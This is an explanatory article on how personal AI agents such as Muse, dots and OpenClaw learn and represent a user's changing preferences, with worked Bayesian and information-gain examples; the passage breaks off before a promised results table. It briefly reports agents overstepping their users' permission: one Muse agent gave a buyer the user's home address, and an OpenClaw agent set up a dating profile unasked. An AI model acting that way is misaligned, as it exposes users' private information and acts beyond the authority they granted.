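# Personal AI agents that learn and represent a user's changing preferences

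## What a personal agent has to know and do

A personal AI agent is software that acts on behalf of one person, its user. Economists and lawyers call someone in the user's position the principal. Most personal agents in 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to text. The agent gives the model tools such as a web browser, access to the user's email and calendar, and sometimes a means of payment. With these it can buy and sell, book appointments, answer messages, and bargain with other people or their agents.

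A chatbot answers a request and waits for the next one. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, a report for the Associated Press, distinguished agents from chatbots by their ability to act. A chatbot can help the user word an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, wrote that ChatGPT began as a place people opened when they needed an answer, whereas the newer agents keep working after the user closes the chat. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes persistence in its definition of the agents it describes, which represent a user's goals, values and constraints across tasks and over time, and keep the user's promises while the user is away.

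Both differences make a wrong idea about the user more harmful. A user can ignore a poor restaurant suggestion from a chatbot, but an agent might book the table and invite the guests before the user finds out. An agent that works for months may also still be relying on what it learned in the first week.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Meta released Muse to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that helps people with their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It runs on a separate virtual computer for each user, where it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. According to Meta, Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a second program on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to approve anything that goes out to the internet. But one user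 told NPR that his Muse had given a buyer his home address without permission (*AI agents can save you money*, 2026).

By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, and shopping was the most common use. NPR cited surveys in which shoppers' trust in agents fell sharply at checkout. People would let an agent look for products but preferred to make the final purchase themselves.

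OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, at first for some of its paying customers. Keverenge reported that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a trial by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. His dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and turned to household uses. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

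OpenClaw is the best-known open-source agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. People run it on their own machines with a language model of their choice and talk to it through a messaging service such as Signal or Telegram. Its record of the user is unusually easy to see. The documentation page *User model* describes USER.md, an optional text file that holds stable preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects, written as directives for future sessions. OpenClaw loads the file at the start of every session.

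A profile is whatever the agent stores about the user's preferences, constraints and values. Some agents keep it in a file that the user can open and read. Others may store it as numbers or in the weights of a model, which the user cannot simply open and read.

### User, preference, constraint and value

Ana, an invented user, lives in a block of 200 households and has just set up a personal agent. She tolerates late music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. She will share a car to work only if it adds no more than ten minutes to the trip, and will pay at most 70 euros a month for a parking space. She is pregnant and wants nobody outside her family to know. In the fourth month after setup, she has a baby and stops tolerating late music, but she does not tell the agent.

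Ana is the user, the person the agent acts for, but an agent usually has other people around it with wishes of their own. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that works for a project manager on the day of a product launch. Engineers find a defect that blocks the release. The agent may postpone the internal launch and tell the teams that relied on the old date, because the manager could do so. The manager could not overrule the engineers or change what the sales team has promised a customer, so the agent may not either, though an agent that mistook the whole company for its user would do both.

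An agent might also mistakenly represent its supplier's interests instead of the user's. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn money when the user buys something, but not when the best advice is to buy nothing. That incentive is a reason to keep asking whose interests Muse serves, although it alone is not evidence that Muse pushes purchases.

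A preference is a ranking of options that the user would give up for enough of something else. Ana's view of late music is a preference, and it depends on the day of the week. Suppose a neighbour wants to hold a birthday party on a Sunday and offers her a month's free use of a parking space in return. If her agent has recorded "no music on Sundays" as an absolute rule, it refuses, and Ana never hears of an offer she might have accepted. Newton's radio invitation is a real example of the same problem. A calendar entry may be fixed, or its owner may be glad to move it for a good enough reason, and an agent can seldom tell which from the calendar alone.

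A constraint is a limit the agent may not trade away. Ana's 70 euros is one (economists call it her reservation price, the most a buyer would pay), as are the ten minutes and the secrecy of her pregnancy. Suppose the agent finds one parking space at 68 euros a month and another at 58, but the cheaper one depends on a discount for expectant mothers that requires proof. If the agent treats secrecy as a preference worth 8 euros a month, the 10 euros saved outweigh it, and the agent sends the proof. Valuing secrecy more highly would only prevent this until someone offered a larger discount. The agent should first remove every option that would reveal the pregnancy or cost more than 70 euros, then rank the rest. Ana can still lift a limit herself, so the agent may show her a space at 72 euros, but it may not accept it.

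Wu and colleagues give a similar example from finance. A user has told the agent to buy an asset and has also limited how much of the portfolio may be at risk. If the market moves so that the purchase would break that limit, the agent should pause the order and ask the user, even though the instruction to buy still stands.

A value is a broader commitment by which the user judges their own preferences. One service NPR mentions is advice to skip the morning latte to stay within a weekly budget for treats. The user prefers the latte and buys it most mornings, but also wants to live within their means and, looking back over the month, may wish they had bought fewer. An agent that learns only from purchases would set up a standing order for lattes. An agent that treats thrift as a rule and blocks the card at the café makes the opposite mistake, because the user can no longer decide when a treat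 is worth the money.

### Acting for a user and standing in for one

A personal agent can do two jobs on a user's behalf. It acts for the user when it produces a result that serves them well, and it stands in for the user when it gives the answer they would have given. The two often coincide, so it is easy to test an agent on one job and then trust it with the other.

NPR reported that Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, gave the AI agent Muse access to his inbox to clear out old emails. Muse found a receipt for dress shirts, about $70, and an advertisement for the same shirts at a lower price, and suggested that he ask the shop to match it. When the shop refused, Muse proposed wording for a one-time courtesy exception. Lindsey sent it and received $54.11. He said he "never would have thought of it". Muse served him better than a faithful copy of him would have, because a copy would only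 have cleared the emails.

Suppose the residents' association in Ana's block asks all 200 households whether late music on Saturdays is acceptable. In the first month, Ana's answer is yes. An agent that considered only her welfare might conclude that she needs her sleep because she is pregnant, and answer no. She might be better rested as a result, but the association would have counted an opinion she does not hold. If the agent gave its reason, the neighbours would also learn that she is pregnant.

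The agent has to answer as the user would whenever other people take the answer as the user's own, as they do with votes, surveys, personal letters and consent. For refunds and price comparisons, the user mostly wants a good result, and an agent that imitated the user perfectly would serve them poorly. If Ana tends to let refund deadlines pass, for example, an agent that copied her would let them pass too. Bargaining involves both kinds of work, because Ana's own judgment has to determine which terms are acceptable, while the agent's tactics may be much better than hers.

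An agent can fail to represent its user even when no money is lost. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on an experimental dating platform and was screening possible matches. Luo had set the agent up to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, but he had not explicitly told it to look for a partner. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

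Researchers set different goals for personal agents, sometimes within one paper. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines the goal as acting for the user: the agent should choose the behaviour with the highest expected reward, where the reward reflects how satisfied that particular user is with the whole interaction. Wu and colleagues require an agent to "make decisions as the user would", which means standing in for the user. But their proposed score for agents measures the value delivered to the user, so an agent could score well while seldom deciding as its user would have.

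Their score does count the user's own effort, which both jobs involve. An agent that asked Ana about everything would rarely misrepresent her, but it would save her very little effort. Wu and colleagues define an Agentic Oversight Index, AOI = U − λP. U is the value of the result minus the agent's running costs, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the effort the user spends steering and checking the agent, relative to doing the task without it, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts. Suppose a parking search is worth 50 euros to Ana and uses 5 euros of computing. With a reference scale of 50 euros, U is the hyperbolic tangent of 45/50, about 0.72. Let λ be 0.5. If supervising the agent takes a fifth of the effort of searching alone, the index is 0.62. If it takes as much effort as searching alone, the index drops to 0.22 for the same parking space. These figures are invented, and λ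 is a matter of choice, so the index is better for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for grading any one agent.

How much the agent may do unasked is therefore a setting, and Wu and colleagues distinguish four levels of it. For Ana's parking space they would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the agent does | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Lists available spaces | Compares, writes to the owners, decides |
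| L1 | Contacts owners and collects offers | Steers the search and picks an offer |
| L2 | Negotiates and settles routine points | Steps in at a few checkpoints, such as the signature |
| L3 | Negotiates and signs | Reads the record afterwards and can withdraw the authority |

One agent can work at different levels in different areas of life. Wu and colleagues see Muse and dots as moving from L1 to L2, because both carry work forward on their own but the user still sets the goals and decides when consequential steps may go ahead.

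### The cycle

An agent like Ana's has to learn what she wants, act on it, accept correction, notice when her preferences change, tell others what they need to know, and reach agreements with them. It then repeats these steps, using what it has learned.

The first half of this is standard in the research literature. Xu and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as a rule for choosing an action, π(a | s, h, p), omitting the subscripts for time and user. The action is a, s is the situation outside the agent (a request, a web page, a seller's reply), h is the agent's current working state, and p is its representation of this user's preferences. An agent that treats all users alike follows the same rule without p. The agent updates h after each action and revises its estimate of p as it gathers data about the user. An agent is personalised if the same request can lead to different results for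 different people. For example, "Find me a parking space" should lead to a space below 70 euros for Ana and may lead to one at 110 euros for the family upstairs.

Ana can state some of her wishes, such as the 70 euros. The agent has to infer others from what she does, and it will sometimes infer wrongly. Suppose it counts only driving time and accepts a shared ride that adds fourteen minutes once the wait at the corner is included. If Ana cancels, the agent should start counting waiting time toward the ten minutes, without concluding that she no longer wants to share cars.

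The baby is harder for the agent to account for, because Ana does nothing in the fourth month that looks like a correction, such as giving an instruction or canceling something. Her wishes have changed but her profile hasn't, so the agent has to infer the change from indirect signs or think to ask her.

Disclosure and agreement involve other people, whom the formula treats as part of the situation s. A parking space owner who would have settled for 55 euros has reason to hold out for 70 on learning that Ana would pay it. Yet an agent that reveals nothing cannot close a deal. Wu and colleagues raise the problem with two agents that are arranging a meeting. One is seeking the earliest slot, while the other is protecting its user's time to prepare, and they have to agree on a time without revealing more of either user's preferences than the negotiation requires. Séb Krier proposes personal advocates,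 AI agents that would bargain for each person over everyday conflicts, and these would face the same problem across a whole block of neighbours.

Later steps in the cycle don't correct an error made early on. In the fifth month, a neighbour's agent asks whether a Saturday party may run until two in the morning. Ana's agent looks up Saturday in the profile, finds that she tolerates late music, and agrees. Ana is awake with the baby when the music starts. Her agent acted on a preference she no longer has, which is a belief-update failure, even though it revealed no secret and broke no limit she set.

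## Finding out what a new user wants

Ana's agent starts with an empty profile of her. It can ask her what she wants, interview her at more length, look through her past bookings and purchases, or write something for her and see what she changes. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply they want. The two often differ, and neither is always the better guide.

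### Statements, interviews, past choices and edits

Users can state a preference exactly, even for situations that have never come up. Ana can set her limit of 70 euros for a parking space in one sentence, whereas an agent could watch her park for years without discovering it. Xu and colleagues describe such explicit signals as often highly informative but typically sparse. People also leave out what they take for granted. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

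People also describe the life they would like to lead, which may differ from the one they do lead. Ana might say that she cycles to work when it is dry, though she nearly always takes the bus. Her answer is good evidence of what she values, but her agent shouldn't rely on it to book tomorrow's trip. Answers about imagined situations can also be a poor guide to what people will want in practice. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how far they would involve AI agents in everyday tasks without using an agent for any of them. The paper warns that such preferences may change once people experience real errors, benefits and costs.

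An interview can bring out what a single statement omits, because the agent can follow up. "Would you accept a nine-hour layover to save 200 euros?" would have helped the traveller. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model conduct such conversations itself, an approach they called generative elicitation. Interviews take more of the user's time, and people can still describe their ideals in them. (Researchers also use long interviews to test how well an agent represents someone, which is a separate purpose.)

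An agent can learn from Ana's past choices without taking up her time, and she made those choices with real money. But it is hard to tell whose choices they were and what she was choosing between. Google has published a list of such mistakes for Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and search history. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought as a birthday present for a brother, household accounts that several people share, and a book that the user returned the day after buying it. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) adds the example of a user who doesn't love golf but took hundreds of photos at a golf course because they love their son, who plays.

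Habit is harder to spot, because the choices really are the user's own. Suppose Ana started taking the bus before her town had shared taxis, and has now taken it on 600 mornings. An agent that counts each morning as a new decision against the taxi will be very sure that she prefers the bus, even though she has never compared the two.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that people often revise an assistant's text before using it, so ordinary use produces evidence of what they want without anyone having to ask for it. In their example, a user turns a paragraph about the history of farming into a bulleted list. That user may want bullet points everywhere, only in summaries, or only that day, and the edit alone is not enough to tell which.

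Ellis and Huang compared statements with choices. They had 267 adults in the United States choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then make 13 more similar choices. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. The model predicted 65% of the later choices with no information about the person, 71% with the instructions, and 74% with the earlier choices. Two choices from the harder problems were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, but two from easy problems, most of which had one clearly better lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%.

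The written instructions seem to have done worse because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, a copy of Claude using only that description predicted 73% of the later choices, which was not statistically different from the result using the choices directly. But the design also favoured choices, because the later problems closely resembled the earlier ones. An agent would learn much less about Ana's preferences for parking spaces from her taxi rides than it would about someone's choice in a fourteenth lottery from their first 13.

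People also differed widely around this average. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When asked which source the agent should use, 56% of the people for whom one worked better picked that one, which is not significantly better than chance. An agent should therefore collect both kinds of evidence and check each against what the user later does, rather than let the user pick one.

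### What one taxi ride reveals

To learn from a choice, the agent needs a rule that connects what Ana values with what she does. The rule has to allow for the days when she does something else because she is tired, distracted or carrying a suitcase. The usual one is the logistic choice model, or logit. For a choice between a taxi and a bus it reads

P(taxi | v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(vt − c)))

Here v is the value of a saved minute in euros, t is the number of minutes the taxi saves, and c is how much more the taxi costs than the bus. The taxi's net benefit is vt − c. The sensitivity β sets how reliably Ana picks the better option. She is equally likely to pick either option when β is zero, and almost always picks the better one when β is very high.

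Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three values that Ana might place on a saved minute, 0.20, 0.50 or 1.00 euro. A shared taxi costs 6 euros more than the bus and saves 15 minutes, and β is 0.5 per euro. If a minute is worth 0.20 euro to her, the saved time is worth 3 euros, so the taxi leaves her 3 euros worse off. The chance that she takes it anyway is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 0.18.

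When Ana takes the taxi, the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(v | taxi) = P(taxi | v) × P(v) / P(taxi)

The agent multiplies each old probability by the chance of a taxi ride under that value, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the results add to 1. Because the old probabilities are equal here, it can divide 0.18, 0.68 and 0.99 by their sum, 1.85.

| Value of a minute | Net benefit of the taxi | Chance she takes it | Probability if she took the taxi | Probability if she took the bus |
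|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.20 | −€3.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| €0.50 | €1.50 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| €1.00 | €9.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

One ride makes the lowest value unlikely, but the other two are still plausible. The agent would have learned more from a bus ride, which would have almost ruled out the highest value.

All this assumes that the ride was Ana's own and that she paid for it. Suppose the agent estimates a one in four chance that she ordered the taxi for a visitor, and expects a visitor to take taxis about as often as it had expected Ana to. It should then weight the new probabilities by three quarters and the old ones by one quarter, which gives 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. If it knows that the ride was for a visitor, it should leave her profile unchanged.

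*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) made the same inference on a large scale, using 1.9 million requests to Liftago, a service in Prague whose drivers bid for each trip. A rider sees a few offers, often with a cheaper car further away and a more expensive one close by, and picks one or none. The researchers estimated that riders would pay an average of $13.21 to avoid an hour of waiting. The top quarter of riders valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between riders that time of day and place did not explain, so an average would be a poor guess for many individuals. The researchers also let riders' sensitivity to price differ between working hours and other times, partly because an employer may pay for a business trip.

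Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring goals from behaviour. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applied the idea to what people say while booking flights. The system represented a user's preferences as weights on price, airline and other features. It revised its estimate of these weights after each request, so that it could later choose among flights the user had not discussed.

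A language model that reads a list of someone's choices does not necessarily follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, on recommending one of three flights in each of five rounds, and compared their recommendations with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Without fine-tuning, the model agreed with the program about a third of the time, as chance would predict. A version trained on the flights that users actually preferred agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the program's own recommendations, including its wrong guesses, agreed 84% of the time.

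Larger models seem to need less help. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude scored 74%, about the same as the 75% scored by a standard economic model of risk-taking with logistic errors, fitted to the same 13 choices. A developer can also use ordinary code for the arithmetic.

Many preferences can't be expressed as a price per minute. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five competing descriptions of the user in plain language, such as "this person wants concise implementation details." After each choice, a language model estimates how likely that choice would have been under each description, and the program adjusts the descriptions' weights much as in the taxi example. On conversations with 50 real people, the method predicted 61% of choices after 20 turns, compared with 54% for the best alternative, a running summary of the user's preferences.

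### Choosing the next question

Instead of waiting for Ana to travel again, the agent can ask whether she would pay a certain amount extra to save 15 minutes. Some amounts teach it more than others. A common way to compare questions is by expected information gain, which starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over the possible values, and entropy is measured in bits. Three equally likely values give 1.58 bits, while certainty gives zero. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability.

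This example returns to the first day, before any ride, and assumes that Ana's answers follow the same logistic rule as her choices. If the agent asks about 6 euros, a yes has probability 0.62 and would leave 1.34 bits of uncertainty, while a no has probability 0.38 and would leave 0.93. The average is 1.18, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits. A question about 2 euros has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, because she would probably say yes whatever her time is worth. A question about 10 euros has the highest expected gain of the three, at 0.52 bits.

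A user's answer about one preference can help an agent predict others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system built on this idea. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user the question it expects to be most informative, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. In one of the paper's examples, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if the user strongly rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user likes it.

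The researchers tested CAPE on problems from medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems in each field and 50 simulated users per problem. Users differed in how they wanted an answer explained. On average, a user cared about only two to four of 20 to 30 possible features. Every method that asked questions could ask up to five. A score of 0 means the final answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suited them as well as an answer written with their full profile.

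| Method | Questions | Score across the four fields |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 18–31 |
| The same model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 55–76 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 72–82 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77–87 |

Averaged over the fields, CAPE scored 80.8 and the model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward at the end) scored 68.5. Assuming that the user is like everyone else scored about 75.5 without a single question (third row), so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Adapting the questions to earlier answers contributed little of that gain, since five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones. Without the learned links between preferences, though, the score stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked.

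This suggests that a new agent should start from what similar users want and use its few questions to find out where this user may differ. But the links between preferences can encode stereotypes, so Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response rests on inference and letting them correct it. Their simulated users answered consistently and never changed their minds, whereas real people are less consistent and can change theirs. Preferences about how things are explained are also very different from preferences about how much to pay for parking.

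An agent that asks about a user's preferences badly can give a worse answer than one that doesn't ask. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to an answer that suited the user less than a generic one.

Other systems define useful information differently. *NBQ* (2026) picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the answers to all the other questions in its list. *VISTA* (2026) counts only information about the answers it will later have to predict, and stops asking when the best remaining question is expected to provide less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first. Similarly, Ana's agent could ask about parking first if it has to book parking this week.

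### When a question is not worth asking

Ranking questions by information gain ignores how much an answer would improve the agent's choice of action and how much of a burden answering would be for Ana. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both. The agent estimates how good its best action would be if it acted now, and how good its best action would be on average after hearing Ana's answer. The difference is the value of the information, and the agent asks only if that value outweighs the burden of answering.

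Suppose the agent must book a taxi or a bus for Ana before it has seen any of her choices. The taxi's net benefit is −3, 1.50 or 9 euros, with an average of 2.50, so without asking it should book the taxi. If Ana told it exactly what a minute is worth to her, it would book the bus in the first case and avoid the loss of 3 euros. The average would rise to 3.50 euros, so her answer is worth 1 euro. After she has taken one taxi, the lowest value has a probability of only 0.10, and the same answer is worth about 30 cents. If she values the attention a reply takes at 50 cents, the agent should ask before the first ride but not after it.

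If the taxi costs only 2 euros more than the bus, the taxi is the better choice at all three values of Ana's time. Asking her what her time is worth would then remove all 1.58 bits of uncertainty without changing the booking, so the question has no value for that trip.

The calculation covers a single booking, but the agent can reuse an answer stored in the profile for many bookings. If Ana makes 20 such trips a month, even the answer worth 30 cents a trip is worth about 6 euros a month. That is a good reason for the agent to ask more questions on the first day than any one task would justify.

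Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. Their system uses a language model to estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's replies, so it will ask too few questions if the model is overconfident.

A question's burden on the user depends on how it is worded and whether it was needed. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit of effort for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. For example, an agent can avoid asking a customer to confirm their only order, but it needs to ask which replacement they would accept. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of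 which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

The researchers then limited eight language models to between one and three questions per task in simulated customer service. The limits reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Models that asked more did not gain more from asking. Most of these questions came in the middle of a task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also weighs mid-task questions against the user's limited attention, but an opening interview can waste a user's time in the same way.

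### Asking for limits and enforcing them

These methods suit preferences but are unsafe for constraints, because the choice model can't represent a limit. In its formula, enough of one thing always makes up for another. Suppose the agent has learned that Ana values a minute at 0.50 euro, and a shared ride to work would save her 16 euros but add 20 minutes, twice her limit. The lost time counts as 10 euros, so the net benefit is 6 euros, and the model gives a 95% chance that she will accept the ride, even though she has ruled out a delay that long.

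A more flexible model could include a cut-off, but it would still have to learn where the cut-off is. If Ana has accepted detours of four, six and seven minutes, her limit could be eight minutes or thirty. The agent could only find out by offering a detour that is too long, which may give Ana an annoying morning. Even one such mistake about disclosing her pregnancy would be too many, because nobody can take back a disclosure.

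Trying to infer a secret is also intrusive in itself. The agent would have to conclude from Ana's shopping that she is pregnant before it could guess that she wants to hide it. Google tries to stop its assistant from making unprompted assumptions about a user's health, though the assistant will discuss health if the user raises it. An agent can avoid guessing by asking every new user whether there is anything it should never tell anyone outside the family.

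People say "never" more often than they mean it, so the agent should test a stated limit with an offer, such as a month's free parking in exchange for one Sunday of music. If that would change Ana's mind and she is happy for the agent to weigh such offers itself, she has stated a preference rather than a limit. The agent should also ask what would make a user refuse an otherwise attractive option, because people forget to mention some of their limits. If it had asked the traveller what would make them refuse the cheapest flight, they would probably have mentioned the layover.

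A language model may not respect a limit it has been told about. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among the known problems of Google's assistant. For example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later the assistant suggests a steakhouse. Ellis and Huang found something similar when they gave models both a person's choices and the written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Those instructions described tastes, which a model may reasonably weigh against other evidence, but a model should follow a spending limit every time.

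The limits belong in ordinary program code that the model cannot change. That code can filter the parking spaces before they reach the model and check the amount again before any payment leaves the account.

It also helps to keep Ana's own words separate from what the agent has found or concluded. The agent that Zhang and colleagues designed stores each of the user's replies word for word in a record that the model can add to but not rewrite, and it stores its search results elsewhere. A larger size in stock therefore isn't recorded as a wish for a larger size, and an advertisement's claim that nobody parks in Ana's street for less than 80 euros can't raise her limit.

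Code can check a price or a number of minutes with certainty, but it can't as easily check whether an agent has revealed a secret. A filter for the word "pregnant" would block the most obvious disclosure but miss an application for an expectant mothers' discount.

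## Learning from corrections during use

However well an agent questions a new user, it will sometimes act on a wrong idea of what they want. If the user objects, the objection is unusually good evidence, because it concerns a real situation and comes from someone who has just seen the result. The agent can still draw the wrong lesson from it, or store the right lesson and then not use it.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, called PAHF, for learning from such objections. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted an agent that starts with no data about a user and keeps learning for as long as it works for that user.

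### The PAHF loop

A PAHF agent keeps short notes about each user in plain language. When Ana asks for something, it goes through five steps:

1. It searches its notes for those closest in meaning to the request and the situation.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks Ana and stores her answer.
3. It acts.
4. If Ana says the result is wrong, a language model decides whether her reply contains anything personal worth keeping. "Thank you" does not, but "I prefer the taxi when I have shopping" does.
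5. The model condenses the reply into a note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model merges the two and overwrites the old one. Otherwise it adds a new note.

Suppose Ana asks for a ride home in her first week. The agent has no notes, so it asks, and she chooses the bus. A few days later it books the bus again, but she is carrying shopping and tells it she wants a taxi when she has shopping, so it adds that condition to its note. After the baby arrives, it books a bus once more. Ana replies that she now always takes a taxi home, and the agent rewrites the note.

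The agent made, or would have made, two kinds of error. In the first week it lacked knowledge and could detect this, so asking a question was enough. Later it was confident but wrong because its notes gave a clear answer that was incorrect, first because it didn't apply on shopping days and then because Ana's preference had changed. Nothing in her request suggested that the notes were wrong, so the agent had no reason to ask.

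PAHF's theory counts errors with a simple loss. In round t the agent takes action aₜ, and the best action under the user's current preferences is aₜ*:

Lₜ = 1 if aₜ ≠ aₜ*, and 0 otherwise

The agent tries to keep the sum of these losses over all T rounds low. Choosing the wrong bus and disclosing a pregnancy each add 1 to the sum, so the loss suits everyday preferences but gives no special protection to constraints.

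### Where the error bound comes from

Suppose neighbours ask Ana's agent 100 times whether they may play late music on a Saturday. She agrees at first, then changes her mind for good at one of the requests, each equally likely. The requests look the same before and after, and the agent never learns from corrections, so its answers can't depend on when she changed her mind.

At request t, the chance that Ana has already changed her mind is t/100. A yes is wrong with that probability, and a no is wrong with probability 1 − t/100. The agent's best plan is to say yes to the first 50 requests and no to the rest, without any idea of what she wants. Its expected number of errors is

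Σ min(t, T − t) / T ≈ T/4

or 25 out of 100. (An agent that always said yes would average about 50.) With 1,000 requests the best plan would still produce 250 errors. The share stays constant however long the agent works, which the paper writes as Ω(T), meaning that errors grow at least in proportion to T. An agent that takes corrections makes one error after the change, hears about it, and updates its notes. If preferences change at most K times, it makes at most K such errors.

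In the proof, an agent can ask questions only when it is unsure. An agent that checked with Ana before every tenth request would discover the change after at most nine errors, without any corrections. Corrections are therefore necessary only for agents that never check whether their notes are still right, though that is probably most agents.

Missing knowledge contributes the other part of the bound. The paper calls a round ambiguous if even the best guess would be wrong with at least some fixed probability ε₀, and writes γ for the share of such rounds. An agent that never asks will make at least ε₀γT errors on average. Now suppose that each question has m possible answers, and that any answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was. After k questions that probability is at most m⁻ᵏ. Over γT ambiguous rounds this comes to at most γT·m⁻ᵏ errors, and adding the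 errors from changed preferences gives

expected errors = O(K + γT·m⁻ᵏ)

The O means that errors grow no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor.

If a user makes 1,000 requests, 200 of them are ambiguous, preferences change three times and each question has four possible answers, then asking one question per ambiguous request gives 3 + 50 = 53. Two questions reduce the total to 15.5, and five reduce it to about 3.2 but require the user to answer 1,000 questions. The formula omits the burden of answering, so another question always lowers the total. It also treats γ as fixed, although an agent that stores the answers should meet fewer ambiguous requests over time.

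### What the bound assumes

The limit of one error per change holds only if the user notices every error and corrects it at once. If Ana reports one error in five, the agent will make five errors per change on average. Liang and colleagues also assume that she answers truthfully and never corrects the agent by mistake, and they name inconsistent feedback as a problem for future work.

The agent must also get every later case right after a single correction. "Not tonight, the baby's asleep" could apply to that night, to all Saturdays, or to any evening when the baby is at home. The benchmark in *AdaMem* (2026) separates corrections that state the underlying preference from those that only supply the right answer and leave the agent to infer the rule from several cases. If Ana's new preference covers four kinds of occasion and she corrects each one separately, the agent makes four errors after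 one change.

When an agent wrongly withholds a suggestion, the user has nothing to correct. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a system can observe a user rejecting a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether the user needed help. Ana, for example, can't object when her agent decides not to mention a shared ride.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested agents with weaker feedback over 500 rounds. For an agent that kept a written profile, hiding the feedback on half the rounds raised cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best choices, from 339 to 355. Noisy feedback raised it to 360. These increases are small, but the researchers chose the hidden rounds at random, whereas real users probably miss some errors much more often than others. For example, Ana will notice if a taxi doesn't come, but not if her agent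 declines an invitation without telling her.

### The four-phase test

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of tasks. In the household tasks, a simulated robot fetched things or put them away for 40 users. The right choice often depended on the user's state. For example, one user normally drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, the agent either chose one of three products or bought nothing for each of 20 users. A product was acceptable only if all its features were, and the researchers included tempting wrong options with just one unacceptable feature.

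The test had four phases. In the first, each agent learned users' preferences from scratch, with feedback. In the second, it faced new tasks without feedback. In the third, it repeated the original tasks with feedback, but the users' preferences had changed. The fourth phase tested the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly in the second and fourth phases.

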